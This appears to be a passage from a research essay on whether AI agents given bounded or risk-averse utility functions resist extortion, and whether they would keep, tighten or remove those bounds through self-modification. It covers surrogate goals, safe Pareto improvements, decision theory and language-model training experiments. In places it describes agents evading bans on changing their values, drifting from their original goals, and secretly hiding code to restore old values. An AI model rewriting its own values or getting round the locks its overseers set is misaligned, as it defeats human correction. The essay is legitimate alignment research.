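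The agent keeps the softer cap through this change of behaviour, because it uses the same utility function in both choices. Thornley and MacAskill care about the change because they want AI systems to remain cautious in practice, but the long-run argument matters less to whether an agent would rewrite its values. Goal preservation gives the agent a reason to keep V, and the argument doesn't show that giving up V would lead to better outcomes as judged by V. Thornley and MacAskill admit that real systems could only approximate the ideal function and might remain open to exploitation, but they attribute this to limited computing power, which no change of preferences would fix.

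The function has no lower bound, which is a more serious limitation for defence against threats. If w can fall below zero, utility falls faster and faster: u(−1,000) is about −22,025, while no gain can be worth more than 1. Thornley and MacAskill give another example, an AI system that wants blue paperclips and wants just as much to avoid red ones. With the same function, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

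Such an agent is hard to bribe but easy to threaten. Suppose it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to keep a promise. The outsider can't win it over even by offering the universe. But suppose that if the agent refused a demand, there would be a 10% chance that a threatener would destroy $1,000 of its wealth. An agent that valued every dollar equally would pay up to $100 to avoid that risk. The risk-averse agent would pay up to about $770, however rich it was. It would pay up to about $177 to avoid even a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If the agent can't go into debt, only its wealth limits its losses, as in Bob's case.

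Designers can't solve this by adding a floor while keeping the cap and constant attitudes to risk. The only increasing functions with constant attitudes to risk at every level of wealth are straight lines and exponential curves, and none of them has both a floor and a cap. An agent with both bounds can still maximize expected utility and resist ordinary money pumps, but its willingness to take a bet will depend on how close it is to either limit. Thornley and MacAskill recognize the danger of having no floor. They advise against giving constant risk aversion to an AI system that cares only about welfare, since it might try to drive humanity extinct to remove a tiny risk of something worse.

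### How a bound could erode

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they optimize perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. ("Bounded" here refers to limited reasoning ability, not limited utility.) Their agent starts with a plan whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. They prove that, by step t, the expected utility it loses from then on can be as large as

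min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Discounting explains why the loss can grow. At the start, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. If that is less than ε, the agent may accept a plan that includes the loss, even though it will be severe when it comes. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss grows as follows, out of a maximum of 100.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
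|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.027 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 918 | 100 |

By step 918, the agent may have turned itself into one that achieves nothing its original values favour. Heavier discounting speeds this up. If γ is 0.9, the maximum loss is 10, and the agent can reach it by step 67.

An agent could lose its floor in this way. Suppose the agent in the running example also has a cap at 100, and each step is a year. It expected a successor without a floor to do 2 worse each year. If its utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this loss is 0.01 a year, or 1 in total with a discount factor of 0.99 per year. That is a hundred times the permitted error, so the agent won't drop its floor immediately. But it could choose a successor that will drop the floor in year 460, because the discounted loss from then on is within the permitted error. If threats were a hundred times rarer,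 it could drop the floor at once. So an agent that seldom meets threats has less to stop it from dropping its floor.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly. If the agent really cares less about later years, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. The problem arises when designers care about the distant future and use discounting only to keep the calculations manageable. The model leaves out human operators, who might notice the change and correct it. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

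Errors in what the agent knows or values don't build up in the same way, provided that it optimizes perfectly. An agent that starts with its utility floor in slightly the wrong place will keep it there. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 out of 100, however long it runs. An error of 0.01 in its beliefs can cause a much larger loss. The upper limit is about 99.5, and Tětek and colleagues show that the true worst case is at least half of that. But this loss is possible from the start and doesn't grow as the agent rewrites itself.

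An agent may also be unsure whether its true values are bounded. Suppose it is 99% confident that they have a floor at −100, thinks there is a 1% chance that they have no floor, and averages the two utility functions using these probabilities as weights. To avoid a 0.1 chance of −1,000, it would concede up to 10.9, slightly more than the 10 it would concede if it were certain of the floor. But to avoid a 0.1 chance of −1,000,000, it would concede up to 91,090, close to the 100,000 that an agent with no floor would concede. All concessions above 100 are equally bad under the function with a floor, so only the other function limits how much more the agent would concede.

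To keep its protection, the agent needs a bound on the average of all the utility functions it considers possible. The average has one if the agent gives sufficiently low probabilities to very low floors. For example, it might give a probability of 0.99 to a floor at −100, 0.0099 to one at −1,000, 0.000099 to one at −10,000 and so on. The average then has a floor at −110. If each floor were instead ten times lower than the last but half as likely, the average would have no floor. The average also has no floor if the agent allows any chance of having no floor, unless it limits how much that possibility can count.

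Whether the bound lasts also depends on how the agent treats evidence about its values. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning would replace an agent's current utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. An agent that is sure its utility has a floor would therefore avoid a process that might remove it. But an agent that already averages over several possible utility functions has reason to welcome evidence about which is right, and may conclude from it that it never had a floor.

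An agent could also lose its bound when it changes how it describes the world. This can't happen in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where utility depends on actions and percepts, and the sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed. But an agent may value things it knows only through a theory, such as lives or dollars. If it counts every harmed person equally and believes that only ten billion people can ever exist, its possible loss is limited. If it then discovers that there could be many more, that limit no longer holds, even though the agent still counts each person as before. A floor that the agent applies after adding up all the harm would stay at the same number, but different events might now fall below it.

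Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar problem with money. An AI system may value dollars only for the paperclips they buy. If it values every paperclip equally and can turn each dollar into one more paperclip, it will not be risk-averse about dollars. Training could make it act as if it were, either by changing how it values paperclips or by giving it false beliefs about what money can buy. In the second case, the bound would vanish as soon as the system learned the truth. Thornley and MacAskill think training is more likely to change the system's values, because the false beliefs would hurt its performance elsewhere.

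### Risk aversion in language models

Designers can't write a cap directly into a language model, so the model would have to learn it, and training can offer only modest sums. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles persists when the stakes are astronomical. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, towards constant absolute risk aversion with a = 0.01, using choices with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it a choice between "Cooperate", with a better chance of a moderate payment, and riskier options such as "Rebel", with a lower chance of a vast fortune.

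| Method | What the researchers did | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Tested the original model | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained the model to imitate risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Did the same, but included questions with equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trained it on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusted its internal activity while it answered | 39% |

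The effect persisted, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues replicated it in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in Gemma and Llama models, but concluded that the models were not yet consistent enough for risk aversion to be a reliable failsafe. An agent with the target utility function would choose "Cooperate" every time, since no fortune could have a utility above 1. Answers about small prizes also give little evidence of a cap, because at $100 the target function has reached only 63% of its limit, and an unbounded function could fit the same training answers closely.

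The models in the experiment chose between gambles. Nobody threatened them, and they had no opportunity to change their own values. The results therefore bear more on whether training can produce something like a cap than on whether a system would keep it.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the same preference as a character trait. They wrote lists of first-person statements describing a risk-averse agent, and trained four newer Qwen and Gemma models to answer without the list as they would with it. The Gemma models learned the trait much better than the Qwen models when tested on the original question format. But when the researchers changed the format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or making the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the original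 questions. For Gemma, the older training methods did as well or better in these formats. One Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable bets close to the point where it should have been indifferent.

All four models readily followed the description when it was in their instructions, but that gives no protection if someone removes the instructions. Training the trait into the models avoids this weakness, but it also made all four more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The researchers didn't test whether that preference extended to the models' decisions about rewriting themselves. If it did, it would act like heavier discounting, which in Tětek and colleagues' model lets an imperfect agent lose its original values sooner.

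## Whether a bound adopted as a deterrent would be kept, tightened or removed

An agent that has always had a floor on its utility has reason to keep it. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues supports this, but it does not cover threateners who inspect an agent's values and adjust their demands. An agent that adopted its floor to deter threats faces such threateners, so changing its values also changes the threats it will face.

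The agent considered this when it replaced U with V, and it has as much reason to consider it afterwards. With a floor at −100, it still loses 0.5 a year to threats, and another change might reduce that loss. Writers on threats have examined a similar problem with surrogate goals, which an agent adds to its values as decoys for threats.

### A platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, the target wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so a threatener can demand money by threatening to kill her. She therefore gives herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The threatener can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, ideally just as often as before, but if she refuses and the threatener follows through, he makes a sphere rather than killing her. Her adopted values are V = U + W, where U is her original values and W is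 the new aversion.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. Baumann chose an aversion to a kind of sphere that hardly ever occurs naturally, so that the aversion wouldn't distract the target from her other goals. An aversion to murder would be a poor choice because a death threat would threaten both the original goal and the surrogate. Baumann also suggests making the aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

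A surrogate goal doesn't reduce what a threatener can extract, so it wouldn't help the target in the running example, where the target always gives in. If the target instead refuses one threat in five by mistake and has no floor, it loses 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 a year in concessions and 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 a year when threateners follow through. If it adopts an aversion to spheres, valuing each at −1,000, and threateners switch to threatening to make spheres, it still loses the 4 but avoids losing the 1, as measured by U.

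### The deletion objection

Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea and rejected it. His Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk* is about keeping AI systems far from any design that could cause a fate worse than death. It describes a hypothetical AI that regards a piece of paper with a certain long number on it as the worst possible thing. Extorters would threaten to make such papers. If a hardware error reversed the sign of the AI's utility function, the AI would fill the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

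Yudkowsky objected that the AI would not keep this aversion. It would realize that people would make the paper only because its own utility function singles the paper out, so it could prevent this by leaving W out of its successor's values. Baumann adds that the agent might instead deflect threats again, this time away from spheres, because an agent that really dreads spheres has the same reason to do this as it once had to deflect threats away from its life.

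The example with mistaken refusals suggests that replacing W is often more tempting than deleting it. Judged by V, the agent with the sphere loses 5 a year, 4 in concessions and 1 in spheres. If it deletes W, threateners go back to threatening the original harm, which is equally bad under V, so it still loses 5. If it replaces the sphere with a cube, it loses only 4, because cubes don't affect V. Deletion helps only if the surrogate attracts more threats, or stronger ones, than the original goals did. That could easily happen, since, as Baumann points out, death threats are illegal and making a sphere is not. It could also happen with Yudkowsky's piece of paper, which is easy to make and counts as worse than anything else.

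Replacing one surrogate with another need not harm the agent's original goals. U remains part of its values at every step, and each threat still targets something that doesn't affect U. The main difficulty is that the agent has to convince threateners of each new change, and a threatener that hasn't heard of the cube will keep threatening spheres or go back to threatening the original goals.

### Keeping the surrogate goal

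Yudkowsky's own suggested patch is to choose an event that the agent wouldn't otherwise care about but that would happen at least once without any threat. A successor without W would let the event happen, which the current agent counts as a loss. The aversion must be weak enough, or the event easy enough to prevent, that the agent doesn't neglect everything else. In the example, switching from the sphere to the cube saves 1 a year. The agent will keep the sphere only if spheres would otherwise appear by themselves in more than one year in a thousand, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

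An agent that could tell threats from accidents could get around this patch by keeping its aversion to naturally occurring spheres and dropping its aversion to those that threateners make. It would then have no reason to let accidents happen, and threateners would have nothing to use against it. But recognizing threats reliably is difficult, so the patch may work better in practice than in theory.

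Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, for example by caring about keeping them for their own sake. In the comments on his post, he asked what would go wrong if the agent had a rule against changing its aversion to spheres. The answer was that an agent barred from one way of reaching its aim looks for the nearest way still open. It might change its decision rule to stop giving in to extortion, which can amount to a change of values. It might even end its own existence if it found the prospect of spheres bad enough. Another suggestion was to let the agent adjust how much it minds spheres, within fixed limits, but not how it ranks other outcomes. Baumann also thought that threateners might punish an agent for deleting a surrogate goal, because deletion improves its bargaining position at their expense. If so, the agent has a reason to keep the goal even without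 a rule.

The objection doesn't arise if the agent never changes its values. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, can respond to threats of spheres as if it minded the spheres while still caring only about U. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) describes the required behaviour without mentioning values. The target has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goals that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then prefers the surrogate threat, and neither side has a reason to change its demands by more than a tiny amount.

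Oesterheld and colleagues built something like this from language models, with burning money as the surrogate threat. In their three-step method, ordinary code first prompts a model to check whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt tells the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat the sender would otherwise have made, such as spending the same $100 on hostile advertisements. The code then prompts the model for a response, without mentioning surrogate goals or burned money.

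On 101 test scenarios, this three-step method and further training both made responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary threats much more closely than a simple instruction did. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. A model used with this method doesn't have to care about burned money, so it has no such concern to remove. The people running the code could remove the extra steps, but they would judge whether to do so by their original goals, which the steps serve. The models in the experiments could only give in or refuse, so the results do not show whether a model trained to have the surrogate goal would remove it.

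### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed surrogate goals into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original, however the players' representatives would have played it. The players don't need to estimate how likely each outcome is or agree on what would be fair.

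In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or hold back. By default, both commissions raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were war.

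| Who demands the desert | Value with armies | Value the commissions are told to use without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash no longer leads to war. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because an unarmed country would otherwise be vulnerable.

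The proof assumes that the representatives play games of identical structure in the same way, and that they ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that the second assumption will usually hold only if the representatives can't make binding commitments or delegate to others in turn. The proof therefore excludes the situation Yudkowsky objects to, and doesn't answer his objection. If a commission really regarded an unarmed clash as war and could appoint a subcommittee, it would have the same reason to add another layer of pretence as the agent had to replace its sphere with a cube.

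Later work relies less on altered values. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation, in which programs bargain as they otherwise would but switch to an outcome better for both if they would have ended in conflict. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players play a game with tokens and commit to real actions that depend on its result. They can also commit to destroying some of their own utility or transferring it to each other. These methods give the agent no new aversion that it could later delete, but it still has to keep its commitments.

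Even a harmless substitute for conflict can make bargaining worse. An agent that expects little harm from conflict may demand more, and others who foresee this may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni therefore thinks an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that when it sets its demands, it really wants to avoid the threats they might provoke.

### Why the agent would not restore its old values

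An agent that cares about outcomes below −100 attracts threats to bring them about, so it adopts a floor to delete that concern. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives it no reason to restore the concern, but may give it a reason to delete more of what it cares about.

Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is close to a floor on utility. He recommends that early AI systems not represent the things people dislike more than death, and suggests that people labeling examples for such a system could give death and everything worse the same label. A commenter replied that the designers' reasons for leaving these outcomes out, resistance to blackmail and to errors, are also reasons for an AI to change its own utility function. The commenter added that such an AI would be indifferent between extinction and something worse.

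In the running example, the agent with a floor at −100 loses 0.5 a year to threats. If it went back to U, it would again concede up to 100 each time. A concession of 100 counts in full under V, so the agent would lose 5 a year by V. In return, its successor would take the precaution that stops severe harms from becoming extreme, which is worth 0.9 a year by U but nothing by V, because both harms count as −100 under V. Lowering the floor only part of the way would also be a loss by V, since V includes the larger concessions but not the benefit.

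An agent with a utility cap of 100 would keep it, because it sees no added benefit in years that would otherwise be worth 5,000, and threateners could extract more from it without the cap. But it has little reason to lower the cap. If its years are normally worth 100, lowering the cap to 50 would save at most 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.25 a year in concessions and lose the agent about 50 a year in gains it still values. A floor is easier to tighten because the agent spends little time near it.

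### How far the floor would rise

The agent with a floor at −100 can consider moving it to −10. This would reduce its concessions from 0.5 to 0.05 a year. As in the earlier comparison, the agent would also let a moderate harm become severe with probability 0.002 a year and extreme with probability 0.002 a year. Under V, each of these outcomes is 90 worse than a moderate harm, so the expected loss from letting them happen is 0.004 × 90 = 0.36 a year. Adding the remaining concessions gives 0.41, which is less than 0.5, so the agent moves its floor.

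With the bound at −10, the agent is still averse to moderate harms but counts anything worse as equally bad. Dropping this aversion too would avoid the remaining loss of 0.05 a year. But suppose that without it, the agent would carelessly let a harm happen in an extra 2% of years. By its current values, that is an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 a year, which is more than 0.05, so it stops tightening the bound at −10.

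| Change of floor | Saved in concessions | Neglected harms, by the values held before the change | Does the agent make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to −100 | 4.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| −100 to −10 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Yes |
| −10 to 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | No |

Measured by U, however, the second change makes the outcome worse. Moving the floor from −100 to −10 raises the agent's total yearly loss from 1.4 to 2.21. The tighter floor raises the yearly chance that the agent lets an extreme harm happen from 0.001 to 0.002. An extreme harm is 900 worse than a severe one under U, so the added chance contributes 0.9 a year that V leaves out.

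The size of the harms cancels out of the agent's decision, as it did when the agent used U to choose its first floor. The agent tightens its floor if the yearly chance of a threat, multiplied by the chance that the threatener follows through, exceeds the extra chance that neglect will let a harm pass the new floor. The product is 0.005, and the extra chance is 0.004 for a floor at −10 and 0.02 for a floor at 0, so the agent tightens to −10 but not to 0. A small change in these figures could keep it at −100. It would stay there if the extra chance for a floor at −10 were 0.006, or if threats came in fewer than 4% of years. Judged by U, tightening is worthwhile only if threats come in more than 14% of years, so between 4% and 14% the agent makes a change that is worse by its original values.

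Naturally occurring harms therefore play the role for the floor that Yudkowsky wanted a naturally occurring event to play for a surrogate goal. The agent keeps its aversion to moderate harms because they happen often enough without a threatener. It is most likely to drop its aversions to harms that hardly ever happen by accident, which include the worst harms.

The calculation also assumes that threateners notice each new floor, respond to it and don't punish the agent for it. If they ignore it, or if the first floor already stopped the threats, the agent gains nothing from tightening, as measured by V. The agent therefore has the most reason to tighten the floor when the first one reduced the threateners' demands without ending them.

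An agent that foresees all this might still adopt the first floor, since by U it would lose 2.21 a year if it ended up at −10, against 5 with no floor. But suppose that half of the extreme harms that an agent with the tighter floor fails to prevent were worth −10,000, a greater harm than any threatener could inflict, and that an agent with a floor at −100 would still take the precautions that prevent those. By U, the agent would still lose 1.4 a year with the floor at −100, but it would lose 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.99 + 9.99 = 11.21 with the floor at −10. It would tighten its floor anyway, since by V its loss from the neglect is still 0.36. Judging by U, it should then refuse the first floor unless it can prevent the tightening.

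Miller and colleagues describe a similar series of value changes with a worse ending. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its values to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their shared values the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change looked good to the agent that made it, yet the original paperclip maximizer ended up hating paperclips. It could have refused the alliance if it had foreseen this, but it didn't expect the third AI. Miller and colleagues expect agents in a very competitive environment to trade away almost all of their original values a little at a time.

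### Locking the floor

A complete ban on further changes would keep the floor at −100, but it would also prevent changes that would be better by U. If threats later came in 20% of years, for example, a floor at −10 would be better. If the designers had underestimated how many accidents the agent would neglect, the best change might be to remove the floor. A ban would also have to cover the agent's decision rule and any successors it builds, or the agent could get round it.

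In DiGiovanni's example of how a ban could backfire, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a war between AI systems wipes out humanity, and the surviving AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because no one is left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. An exception for any change that reduces extortion would be more dangerous, because it would allow the AI to raise the floor to −10.

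Miller and colleagues propose a more flexible lock. Whenever the agent changes its values, it also gives itself a massive aversion to any later change that would be worse by its earlier values. It then changes again only when the change is acceptable by all its past utility functions. In the running example, this lock blocks the move to −10 when threats come in 5% of years and allows it when they come in 20%. The agent has to keep a copy of U and keep making good estimates with it, even though U no longer guides anything else it does.

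A floor limits how strong that aversion can be. With a floor at −100, no outcome can count as more than 100 worse than an ordinary year. Measured by V, tightening gains the agent 0.09 a year, so over about 1,100 years the gains would outweigh even the largest possible one-off penalty. A yearly penalty works better. If the agent counted every year with the tighter floor as 0.9 worse, it would tighten only when threats came in more than 14% of years, the same threshold as under U, because 0.9 is the harm that V leaves out. The designers would need to know that figure in advance. The yearly penalty also makes a new threat possible, since a threatener that could rewrite the agent's values could threaten to do so.

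Designers could instead decide on every change themselves. But they still judge by U, so a threatener that can extract only 10 from the agent could demand up to 100 from them, or demand that they remove the floor. Giving designers this control protects the agent from extortion only if they are harder to extort than the agent was.

### If the threateners disappear

Once nobody is making threats, removing the floor would be better by U, because the floor still loses 0.9 a year through neglected harms. But the agent sees no benefit in removing it, because severe and extreme harms are equally bad by V. A successor that took the extra precaution would be no better by V, and would be slightly worse if the precaution had any downside. A few years of frequent threats could therefore raise the floor permanently, and an agent that had raised its floor to −10 would go on losing 2.16 a year by U.

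An agent deciding whether to adopt a first floor should also count the years after threats end. Measured by U, the agent gains 3.6 a year from a floor at −100 while threats last and loses 0.9 a year afterwards, so the floor is worth adopting only if threats will last for more than a fifth of the time the agent expects to exist. If the floor would soon rise to −10, threats would have to last for about 44% of that time.

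The agent could arrange in advance to return to U. Miller and colleagues consider a secret version of this, in which an AI changes its values to win others' trust but hides a virus near its own code that will later restore its old values. The changed AI doesn't want its old values back, so it uses resources to search for the virus. Others who suspect a virus trust the change less, so the change is less useful from the start. An agent with a floor would have the same reason to search for a hidden switch while threats continued, because returning to U would be 4.5 a year worse by V. If the switch worked only once threats had ended for good, the agent would have almost no reason to remove it.

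It is difficult for the agent to know when it no longer needs the floor, because a long period without threats may show only that the floor is working. If the agent returned to its original utility function U whenever threats stopped, a patient threatener could wait for that and then commit to a demand before the agent could adopt a new floor.

The dormant floor described earlier would avoid the need to switch back, if the agent could recognize threats reliably. Baumann notes in passing that an agent still following its original goals seems to have no incentive to remove such a trigger. The same should hold for a floor, because between threats the agent judges by U, and the trigger is useful by that standard.

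The designers could also have the agent care slightly about what happens below the floor. Suppose V counts each unit between −100 and −1,000 as a thousandth of a unit and is flat below that. The new floor is −100.9, so threateners' leverage over the agent hardly changes. Stopping severe harms from becoming extreme is now worth 0.0009 a year by V, so the agent would return to U if the precaution were free and threats came in fewer than about one year in 100,000. By U, however, it should return once threats came in fewer than one year in 100.

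Under a simpler rule, the agent would follow U whenever V ranks the options equally. It would then remove the floor once threats were impossible, but not while they were only rare. If threats came in one year in a thousand, removing the floor would gain 0.81 a year measured by U but lose 0.09 measured by V, so the agent would keep it. Others could still pay the agent to remove the floor, and a payment worth slightly more than 0.09 a year measured by V would be enough.

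## Committing to refuse threats instead

A floor works by making the agent indifferent to further harm once the floor is reached, and most of its problems come from that indifference. An agent with a refusal policy keeps its original values U, so it still guards against every harm that matters under U. The difficulty is getting an agent with those values to refuse when it is threatened.

### Holding to a refusal

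An agent that decides afresh at each moment will break a resolution never to pay. In the running example, once a threat of −1,000 has arrived, it would rather pay 50 than accept an average loss of 100. It made the resolution to prevent such threats, but keeping the resolution after one has arrived gains the agent nothing.

An agent sometimes has reason to refuse a threat to protect its reputation. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of a schoolyard bully who wants someone's lunch money, which is worth so little that the victim's reputation matters more. But a loss of 1,000 may outweigh any reputation, and an agent that expects no further threats has no reputation to protect.

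A surer method is for the agent to bind itself, for instance by handing the decision to a program it can't alter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He calls it uncontroversial that, in a related puzzle about predictions, an agent able to bind itself beforehand should do so.

But the automaton's owner still wants to pay. When the demand for 50 arrives, it would pay up to 50 more to escape the binding, so the binding must be one that neither it nor any successor it could build can undo. An agent with a floor at −100 needs no such binding, because it prefers to refuse.

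### Refusing without a binding

An updateless agent can also refuse without a lock, because it follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains the idea with a game called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the player for $100. If it lands tails, they give her $1,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, while refusing is worth nothing. An updateless player therefore pays even after seeing heads, when paying can only lose her money.

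The same reasoning can lead an agent to refuse threats. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can predict the target's response perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

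Yudkowsky and Soares compare three targets. Carl follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Eve follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Once the program is running, both must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so they pay the $1,000. The blackmailer blackmails them because she foresees this. Both would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

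Fiona follows functional decision theory, which compares what would happen if her decision procedure gave one answer or another. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that same procedure. If the procedure's answer is to refuse, the blackmailer will have predicted this and not run the program. Fiona never receives a blackmail letter because she would refuse even with one in her hand.

If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, Fiona weighs the losses from each policy.

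| Fiona's policy | Chance of wrong prediction | Chance of blackmail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Any | 100% | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.09% | 0.09% | $900 |
| Refuse | 0.11% | 0.11% | $1,100 |

She refuses if the chance of a wrong prediction is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay at 0.011%, which is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

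Fiona refuses only when refusing is the better policy, which depends on the size of the harm, so she doesn't have a refusal policy in the strict sense. With a 0.09% chance of a wrong prediction, she would not pay $1,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000, but she would pay it to avoid a loss of $2,000,000, because refusing would then lose her $1,800 on average.

Her calculation generalizes. Let r be the share of threats that would still arrive if the agent's policy were to refuse, p the probability that a threatener carries out a refused threat, and L the loss if it does. The best policy is to concede up to r × p × L. In the running example, if refusal would stop four threats in five, an updateless agent concedes up to 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, where an ordinary agent concedes up to 100. It responds to this threat as if it had a floor at −200. But it would concede up to 200 to a threat of −10,000,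 and up to 2,000 to a threat of −100,000. Unless larger threats are also easier to deter, updatelessness reduces leverage by a constant factor, whereas a bound caps it.

### The victim who already faces the harm

Critics reply that an agent already facing the harm should pay. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* sets out objections he raised as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his example, someone can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin them. The blackmailer predicts extremely reliably, but not perfectly, who will pay. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. According to functional decision theory, the victim should still refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

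The example is a little unfair to Fiona. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. But at a low enough error rate she would still accept ruin to save $1, and defenders of the theory have to explain why that is sensible.

One defender argued in the comments that situations where refusers do worse are less likely than those where they do better. Schwarz granted that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he thought a better test was how a theory performs across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Another defence, quoted in the comments, is that the victim may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing makes this very likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could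 make him hypothetical.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. But an agent choosing its policy before any threat arrives doesn't need to settle the matter. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also commit beforehand to whatever policy is best at that point. In a later post, Schwarz describes how the advice to bind oneself leads to theories like Yudkowsky and Soares's. If it is good to be the kind of agent that does well, one might say that such an agent is choosing rationally, not blindly following its plan, when it does what successful agents are disposed to do.

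Other arguments for keeping a commitment don't depend on predictions. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with its current preferences. Some defend not reopening a settled question, and others apply standards of rationality to ways of deliberating instead of single acts. If such arguments succeed, an agent could refuse without being locked in or adopting an unusual decision theory. The dispute still affects deterrence, because a threatener who thinks it insane to accept ruin for $1 will doubt that anyone would do it.

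Schwarz's own remedy is to change the agent's values. If the victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is rational even under causal decision theory, and blackmailers will leave the victim alone. He would design an agent for a world like ours to care about others or have a vengeful streak.

No fixed amount of pride is enough to make the agent refuse every threat if the threatened loss has no limit. In the running example, an agent that refuses under a threat of −1,000 loses 100 on average, so to refuse even a tiny demand it must count conceding as about 100 worse than it otherwise would. Under a threat of −100,000, it must count conceding as 10,000 worse. With a floor at −100, an aversion of 10 to conceding would be enough against any threat.

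### Recognizing a threat

An agent that refuses threats has to recognize them, whatever its reason for refusing. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines a passer-by who will save a drowning child only for $1,000. Under the predictive baseline, this is extortion if the passer-by would otherwise have saved the child for free. But an agent that cares only about paperclips would have let the child drown, so the same demand from that agent is an offer of trade. The refusing agent therefore has to know what the other party values, which the other party may have good reason to hide.

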